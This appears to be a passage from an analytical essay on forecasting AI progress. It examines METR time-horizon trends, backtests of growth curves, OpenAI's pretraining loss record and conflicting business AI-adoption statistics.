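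*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with figures on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Horizons on METR's scale, estimated from the models' scores on a broader capability index, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of such a gap is constant, because real projects are messier than test tasks. A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the growth rate, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If that continues, growth on test tasks will overstate growth in useful work, whichever curve fits the test data.

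### The unequal meaning of equal multiples

All the curves so far count a doubling from 4 to 8 minutes as the same amount of progress as one from 4 to 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that never falls, and estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures.

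Task difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.

The flexible curve also predicted better. Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two models beat a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these AIs, the new horizon estimate falls outside METR's original 95% range.

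The flat stretch does not seem to explain the faster growth since 2023, even though horizons passed through this region during that time. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a score for each AI's ability that doesn't convert difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line assumption had largely smoothed over the flat stretch, and the trend in ability looks the same as METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

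This result makes the choice between growth curves less clear-cut, because the same progress is exponential in hours and roughly linear on the ability scale. To extend the trend beyond the existing tasks, a forecaster has to assume both how ability will change over time and how difficulty rises with task length. The longest tasks take only about 30 hours. Beyond that length, even with steady gains in ability, the horizon would rise suddenly if difficulty levelled off and would seem to plateau if difficulty climbed steeply.

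### The shortage of long tasks

As AI systems improve, METR's measurements depend on fewer tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and from May it labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The formula from step 3 shows why. With s at 0.86, an AI with a 40-hour horizon should solve 80% of eight-hour tasks and 56% of thirty-hour tasks. For a 60-hour horizon, the figures are 85% and 64%. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the AI with the longer horizon should solve only about two more of them. A couple of faulty tasks, or a different choice of penalty in the fit, could change the estimated horizon by as much.

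The lengths of these tasks are uncertain as well. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Kwa relays a colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the estimates were too long and inflated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 50%, the true doubling time between o3 and Opus 4.5, released about seven months apart, would be 271 days instead of 158. The same error would hardly affect the trend since 2019, because it amounts to little more than half a doubling out of 13. Curves that depend on recent changes in the growth rate, such as the early logistic and the faster-than-exponential models, are much more sensitive to it.

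A shortage of long tasks can make progress appear to plateau, if the suite can no longer detect improvement, or appear to accelerate, if the longest tasks are easier than their labeled lengths suggest. Before concluding that the pace of AI progress has changed, a forecaster should check whether the models still fail a substantial number of tasks with measured lengths.

The remedy takes a lot of work. According to a reply in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, it took several researcher-years to obtain even the incomplete human times in the existing suite. The reply predicts that building and timing tasks will get exponentially harder, while the results become less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained.

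*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continues on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

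The update allows METR to measure longer time horizons, but it also changes the tasks used to measure them. In January 2026, a much smaller change of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. A growth rate calculated from Mythos Preview's 16 hours on the old tasks and GPT-6 Astra's working week on the new ones would reflect both AI progress and the change of tasks. METR would have to run the same models on both sets of tasks to separate the two effects.

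## AI capability: choosing curves by how well they predict later data

An exponential and a curve with a very high ceiling fit METR's past data about equally well, so the next step is to fit each candidate curve to earlier data and check how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs this kind of test, called a backtest, with eight curves on four measures of AI capability.

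| Measure | What it scores | First fit uses data up to |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Results on many benchmarks, combined into one number | June 2024 |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Length of software tasks | January 2024 |
| Combined maths index | Questions from several maths tests | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index | Working code, with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 |

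### The expanding-window test

Epoch AI moved the forecast origin forward one observation at a time, starting with four or five points for each curve. At each step it recorded the errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It then chose the curve with the lowest average error at six months.

Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance, so it could not pick the one that gave the most striking result. It also prepared four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with all the main releases of three large companies, and reached the same broad conclusions with each.

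In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
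| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

On METR's measure, y is already a logarithm, so a single straight line means exponential growth in hours. The test can show whether progress sped up, but it gives no evidence on whether progress will level off, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling.

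The reasoning split predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

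Three of the four measures show progress speeding up, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### Why several curves stayed close

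To see how secure each win was, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, or blocks of 10% for the daily versions of the data, and ranked the curves again after each removal. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of twenty models or fewer, a curve can meet that threshold by beating the winner in a single trial.

Several accelerating curves passed, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The six-month horizon makes such near-ties likely. Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours and currently doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023:

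| Curve from now on | Horizon after 6 months | Horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 13 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Growth rate rises by half every year | 15 hours | 410,000 hours |
| Hyperbola, infinite after 5 years | 15 hours | 10 million hours |

METR's margins of error are much wider than the gap between 13 and 15 hours, so a test at six months can't distinguish these three curves. It can rule out a curve that is already too slow, as it did with the single line. Scoring forecasts three years ahead would distinguish the three easily, but the data go back far enough for at most one or two such tests.

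### A split chosen in hindsight

The winning model benefits from hindsight that no real forecaster had. Epoch AI included a separate line for reasoning models because it was clear by 2026 that they had changed the trend. METR's series enters the test in January 2024, but the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out that September. The second line had no points until then, and it could not be fitted until the series included two reasoning models.

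The broken line is a fairer comparison because the data and BIC determine whether it includes a break. But it can detect a break only after some models have departed from the old trend.

Someone forecasting in early 2024 would probably have used a single line. On METR's revised figures, a line from GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes gives a doubling time of about seven months. Extended to November 2025, it predicts a horizon of about 75 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter of METR's estimate of 320 minutes. Giving more weight to recent data would have made the forecast worse, because GPT-4's horizon rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes between its March and November 2023 versions, which looked more like a stall than the start of an acceleration.

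The forecasts in the test are out of sample, but they use data that nobody could have had in quite this form at the time. METR didn't publish the time horizon until 2025. Epoch AI built the maths and WeirdML indices for its own study, with a method that estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so the scores of old models depend partly on how later models did on the same questions.

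The cause of the break is also less certain than the name "reasoning split" suggests. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and written-out reasoning within the same few months. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, adds that the break in the ECI was a break at one company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

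An industry's revenue growth can speed up even when no company's does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. A curve fitted to the total would project further acceleration, but the total can't grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up.

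### Detecting a change of slope

Suppose a time horizon that doubles every 7 months starts to double every 3.5 months. A new frontier model appears every two months, and a typical model lies 40% above or below the trend, as in METR's original series. The forecaster knows the old trend and the date of the break exactly. A standard test at the 5% level would then detect the change as follows:

| New models | Months since the break | Chance of detection | Typical 95% range for the new doubling time |
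|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 26% | Includes the old 7 months |
| 3 | 6 | 60% | 2.4 to 6.3 months |
| 4 | 8 | 90% | 2.7 to 5.0 months |

So a doubling of the growth rate can show up within about half a year, but the size of the increase stays uncertain for longer. Real forecasters do worse, because they have to estimate the old trend and usually choose the break date after looking at the data. If they try many dates, random scatter will often look like a break.

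A one-time jump is hard to distinguish from faster growth. In the example, a jump of about 50% followed by growth at the old rate fits the first three new models almost as well as the true curve. A year after the third model, the true horizon would be six times what the old trend predicts, while the jump curve would predict only 1.5 times.

The ECI has the same limits. In Epoch AI's score table, the frontier rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 3 points a quarter. If that rate doubled, one quarter would add about 3 extra points. That is half the width of the error range for GPT-5.3 Codex alone, which runs from 153.7 to 159.7.

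In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and rejects the idea that a jump alone explains its chart of capability scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, plus a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the data quite well. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is getting the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI got in 2024. If so, the doubling would be a one-time increase to a new constant rate, and another doubling would need a new cause.

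Outsiders can't resolve this from the chart. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

### Dated forecasts and their results

METR's seven-month doubling time is a forecast published in March 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares it with four later models: o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each reached its time horizon one to three months earlier than the curve predicted. At that growth rate, a model three months early has a horizon about 35% above the forecast, which is within the usual scatter. But if each model had been equally likely to land on either side of the curve, the chance of all four being early would have been only one in sixteen. The forecast also fell much further behind actual progress in 2026.

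On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate because growth might have sped up.

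The choice of period matters a great deal here. These are extrapolations from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 at the three growth rates in METR's January revision:

| Period used for the growth rate | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours |

In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had since joined METR, published a revision titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

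The new estimate alone was weak evidence for such a large revision. Its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was compatible with anything from no progress since Opus 4.5 to a twelvefold increase. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally and gave other reasons for the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

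Cotra also gave a reason to expect the measured trend to bend upwards. A month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks that several people could do in parallel. If an AI can do 80-hour tasks and divide up larger projects, its horizon could grow very quickly without a matching gain in skill. A METR colleague therefore proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a large team instead of one person.

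With a few weeks of 2026 left, Cotra's January forecast looks too low but not badly calibrated. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, which is 1.7 times Cotra's median and at the 80th percentile of the forecast. A calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at least that high one time in five. The February guess of more than 100 hours looks too high compared with the same result.

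This conclusion reverses if the time horizon is converted from ECI scores. Naam quotes a conversion that puts the frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September, at 80% success. Horizons at 50% success have been four to six times longer, which would mean more than 100 hours. Naam considers the converted figure far too high for real work because it is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies that the estimate is about 12 minutes. A forecast of "the time horizon" can therefore be too low, about right or far too high, depending on the tasks and the success rate. A forecaster who wants a clear score has to name the test suite and say what happens if METR replaces it.

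### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure the result by the loss, also called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, they calculate it by taking the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, then averaging the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

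In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of its models' loss and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 has begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

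Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits a broken line to this record, which covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's wider range for the speedup, four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

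The recent slope is based on at most eight models, since at least five, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, came before the break. There may be even fewer independent observations, because several releases can share one pretraining run.

The ratio also depends on an unusually flat earlier period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls in total before the break. If the record had started with GPT-4, the earlier slope would have been close to zero and the ratio could have been enormous. The recent slope of 0.156 a year is therefore more informative than the ratio.

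Measurement problems could have exaggerated the contrast. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely.

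If the break is real, the forecast depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated improvements at once, and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, supports the explanation because it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI's regular models down to a level that the larger GPT-4.5 had already reached.

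A backlog makes the long-run average a better guide than the recent slope. Loss fell by about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76.

| Rate assumed from now on | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 1 year |
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to Pachocki, is a partial check. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. The two companies use different test data, so the slopes aren't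 directly comparable.

OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The ECI also sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, so a forecaster can't use a break in one series as proof of a break in the other.

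The next few base models should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its models' loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research, as Pachocki thinks they may by 2027, the steep fall should continue and a similar one should appear at Anthropic.

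## AI adoption: apparent plateaus and revised forecasts

Unlike a time horizon, the share of firms that use AI has an upper limit, so it is easy to mistake a flattening adoption line for the top of an S-curve. In September 2025, the asset manager Apollo published a chart of US Census Bureau data that seemed to show a plateau. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI had fallen from just under 14% to 12% over the summer. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quoted Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Sløk, who saw the start of a slowdown but called the decline small and perhaps temporary.

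### Noise in the Census figures

The data come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the chart showed the average of the latest six surveys. Averaging removes much of the noise, but one unusually low result pulls down six points in a row, which can make the remaining noise look like a trend.

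Few large firms answer the surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that each survey in late 2025 drew about 20,000 responses, 2.2% of them from firms with at least 250 employees, or roughly 440 firms. If 13% of such firms use AI, a single survey has a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% range of about 10% to 16%. The standard error for the average of six surveys is about 0.65 points.

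By that standard, a two-point fall is too large to be chance alone. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) shows that the bureau replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, just as the dip began. About half of the surveys behind the chart's last point therefore came from businesses that had not been in the earlier ones. The response rate was also only around 10% in the winter of 2025–26, so a new sample may bring in a different kind of respondent. Measuring from a peak also exaggerates a fall, because the peak is often partly due to chance. The dip may have been real, but these data can't separate a change in AI use from a change in who answered.

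There was no such dip among firms of all sizes. Allen reports that the share using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, though growth slowed in the second quarter. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a broken line to the same series and found that its slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024, two weeks after an earlier replacement of the sample. A new sample could shift the level once, but would not by itself make the share rise faster for a year. Poleg calls the break exploratory because its date was chosen using the data.

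### The broader question of November 2025

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a bureau document saying that some respondents had answered no to the old question even though they used AI for hiring or accounting. With the new wording, the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. A government shutdown had also left a gap of three surveys between the two questions.

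The two series can't be joined, because the effect of the new wording varied too much across firms. Allen puts the jump at 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, and the rate for large firms more than doubled. A conversion factor from European data would not have worked either. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that in Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applying that ratio to the American figure for early 2025 gives 34%, twice the rate measured with the new question at the end of the year.

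On the new question, the six-survey average for large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The increase is about eight times its standard error, too large to be sampling noise. The bureau was due to replace its sample again in late July, but growth had begun earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use increased between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees, but the change among smaller firms was not statistically significant.

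The summer of 2025 was not a lasting peak in AI use at large firms. Use may have dipped for a few months, but this is unknown because nobody asked the broader question then. The new data also can't show how much of the growth since February was in producing goods and services, the only use the Apollo chart covered.

The new series may also have ended. Willison reports that since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. If the new name changes the answers, forecasters will have only 24 consistent surveys, covering less than a year.

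### Three flat readings in the Ramp index

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks the share of its US business customers that pay for an AI product each month. In June 2025, Mousicos (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that this share seemed to have levelled off at 41% after ten months of growth. Ramp's headlines later went from *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* to *Business AI adoption flatlines* within a month. The later figures come from TechInformed, Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

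| Month | Share paying for AI | Description at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 41% | Levelling off |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | Re-accelerating |
| November 2025 | 45% | Flat |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | Largest monthly rise since April |
| July 2026 | 56% | About 5 points above the previous quarterly report |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | Up 0.66 points on the month |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | Up 1 point on the month |

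A forecaster who assumed in June 2025 that adoption would level off at 41% would have been almost 16 points too low 17 months later. The index was flat in November 2025, but only for that month. It hardly moved again from July to September 2026, and one month of growth since then is too little to show whether this pause has ended.

The series covers tens of thousands of businesses, so random sampling error is small, but small monthly movements may partly reflect changes in the sample and in how payments are detected. The number of businesses rose from around 30,000 in mid-2025 to more than 85,000, and newer customers may differ from older ones. In November 2025, Ramp also changed how it detects payments to Google, which raised Google's share from between 1% and 2% to about 4%.

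Figures for a single supplier are even more misleading. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's share in the Ramp data rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's share went from 14.3% in October 2025 to 44.8% a year later, overtaking OpenAI's 40.6%. An S-curve fitted to OpenAI's customers alone would have made the market look close to saturation, much as in the earlier example of Tesla's Model S.

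### How the definition sets the ceiling

In late 2026, the Census Bureau put business adoption of AI at about 25%, Ramp at about 57% and McKinsey at nearly 90%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of this spread arises because the sources count different things, and what a source counts also limits how high its series can go.

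The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. In October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI. If that share stayed the same and every larger firm adopted AI, the national rate would be only about 56%. Weighting by employment reduces the influence of tiny firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32% of employment.

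Ramp's measure can't reach 100% while some firms use only free tools or AI features built into other software, since neither requires a separate payment. It also covers only Ramp's customers, who may adopt new products earlier than other businesses.

McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that 88% of respondents in 2025 said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up ten points in a year. In 2026 the share was still "nearly nine in ten", according to Benaich. This series must level off because it is already close to 100%. Yet only 7% of the 2025 respondents said their organisation had fully scaled AI, so a measure of full deployment would still be near the start of its curve.

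Surveys of executives can also provide an estimate of the ceiling that doesn't depend on the adoption series. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, and 75% of the executives expected their firms to use it within three years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that in a later round, on balance 4% of firms expected to move from no AI to some. These answers suggest a ceiling of roughly 75% to 80% on this definition of adoption, if executives can foresee their own decisions three years ahead. T-Mobile's early belief that only business travellers would want a mobile phone is a reason to doubt that they can.

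JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* separates cumulative adopters, the firms that have ever paid for an AI service, from current users, the firms that pay in the current period. If the number of current users is flat, adoption may have stopped, or new customers may be replacing those who cancel. An S-curve can fit either pattern, but better retention would restart growth only in the second case.

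### S-shaped curves fitted to AI adoption

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a few quantitative models of how AI spreads. One study applied the Bass model to AI patents, and another applied an epidemic model to more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

In *The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI*, a working paper from the French research group GREDEG, Wang, Yi and Harting (2026) extend the Bass model to two populations, individuals and organisations, which can influence each other. They estimate the basic parameters from surveys in 45 countries between 2020 and 2025, then calibrate the extended model and simulate ten years. In the benchmark run, 50% of organisations use AI by 2029 and 74% by 2033.

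The surveys support only part of this model. Wang and colleagues found that use by individuals strongly speeds up adoption by organisations, but they could not detect imitation among organisations in their two-year panel. Imitation gives the ordinary Bass curve its S shape. In this model, the acceleration has to come from the influence of individuals and from falling barriers to adoption, so the forecast depends heavily on the calibrated size of those effects.

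The abstract gives the two dates without a range or an estimated ceiling, and the ceiling can't be worked out from the dates alone. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 80% can both pass through the two points. The curve with the 100% ceiling implies that about 33% of organisations used AI in late 2026, while the one with the 80% ceiling implies about 24%.

Nobody can test the forecast for 2029 yet, and any future test will need to use the forecast's definition of adoption. More than half of businesses already use AI by Ramp's measure, but only a quarter do by the Census measure, so the forecast could look three years too late or reasonable, depending on the source.

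In mid-2025, when the share of businesses paying for AI was approaching 40%, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted what it called a naive sigmoid to Ramp's data, reweighted to match the mix of American industries. The curve reached about 80% of businesses by 2028. A straight line from 40% to 80% would pass through 55% to 61% in October 2026, depending on when in 2028 it ends, and a logistic with a ceiling of 100% would give 56% to 63%. Ramp's unweighted figure for that month was 56.8%. The projection has held up so far, but a straight line would have too, so the match is weak evidence about the ceiling.

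The new Census series gives forecasters even less to go on. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. All of the following curves pass through those two figures:

| Curve | Early May 2026 | October 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20.8% | 81% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 20.9% | 60% |
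| Straight line | 21.1% | 49% |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 21.0% | 44% |
| Logistic, ceiling 30% | 21.6% | 30% |

The survey's figure for early May was 19.8%, below all five curves, so percentage growth was faster after May than before. No logistic with a finite ceiling passes through all three points. With a standard error of about 0.3 points per survey, the difference is slightly larger than noise would easily explain. But the sample was due to change between the second and third readings, so the apparent acceleration is as doubtful as Apollo's slowdown.

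A simple alternative is to ask firms about their plans. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms' answers in the winter of 2025–26 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The survey showed 19.8% in May, and Ramp's summer report compared its own July figure with a Census reading of 22%, so the expectation was about right, or slightly early. Allen found a similar result for the first half of 2025, when about 9% of firms expected to use AI and actual use was about that high by the end of June. Such answers are useful for forecasting half a year ahead, but firms can't report plans they haven't yet made.

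### Two editions of a user forecast

The market research company EMARKETER forecasts the number of Americans who use generative AI. Its 2025 forecast, Bourne's *GenAI User Forecast 2025*, predicted about 163 million users in 2029, or 51% of internet users. A year later, EMARKETER's *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* predicted 152.9 million monthly users in 2026, 164.9 million in 2027 and 189.3 million in 2030. Under the newer forecast, the number of users would reach the level originally predicted for 2029 two years earlier.

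The apparent upward revision may reflect a difference in definitions. The 2026 figures count people who use generative AI at least once a month, while the summary of the 2025 edition refers only to "users". If the earlier edition counted weekly users, for example, both forecasts could be right.

If both editions count monthly users, the revision mostly changes the starting point. The 2025 edition forecast that growth would slow from 9.8% in 2026 to 5.8% in 2029. Those rates and its forecast of 163 million users in 2029 imply between 128 and 138 million users in 2026. The new figure for 2026 is 11% to 20% higher. The new edition forecasts growth of only about 4.7% a year from 2027 to 2030.

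EMARKETER has raised its forecast for the number of users, but comments that saturation seems to be coming faster than expected. Both can be true, because the comment can apply to growth rates. A reader who saw only the headline about slowing growth could easily conclude that the company had lowered its forecast.

### Comparison with household technologies

Past technologies offer a guide to speed. Epoch AI took a well-known chart of American household technologies, from electricity to the microwave oven, and measured how long each took to reach given shares of households. The time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years for technologies of about 1900 to around 17 years for those of about 2000. Extending these trends to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, gives the following expectations:

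| Share reached | Expected from past trends | ChatGPT, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |
| 50% | 12 years | – |
| 70% | 13 years | – |

ChatGPT reached the first two levels about four times as fast as the trend. The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. Its trends include only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, which is the survivorship bias described earlier. Epoch AI estimated ChatGPT's American users from the US share of visits to the website. The older figures are for households, while ChatGPT's are for people, which probably understates ChatGPT's lead, since a household counts if even one member is a user. On the other hand, opening a free website takes far less commitment than wiring a house.

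A fast start is also poor evidence about later growth. A logistic with a ceiling of 100% that passes 10% after two years and 30% after two and a half would reach 70% around the end of 2025. EMARKETER expects 45% of the population to use any generative AI tool at least monthly in 2026, which is a much looser measure than weekly use of ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts the figure higher, at 62% of individuals in May 2026, but that also covers all generative AI tools. Adoption was exceptionally fast but slowed well before this logistic would have.

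### Users, intensity and revenue

The number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that only a quarter of generative AI users use it every day, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. Total use could grow many times over even if the number of users stayed the same.

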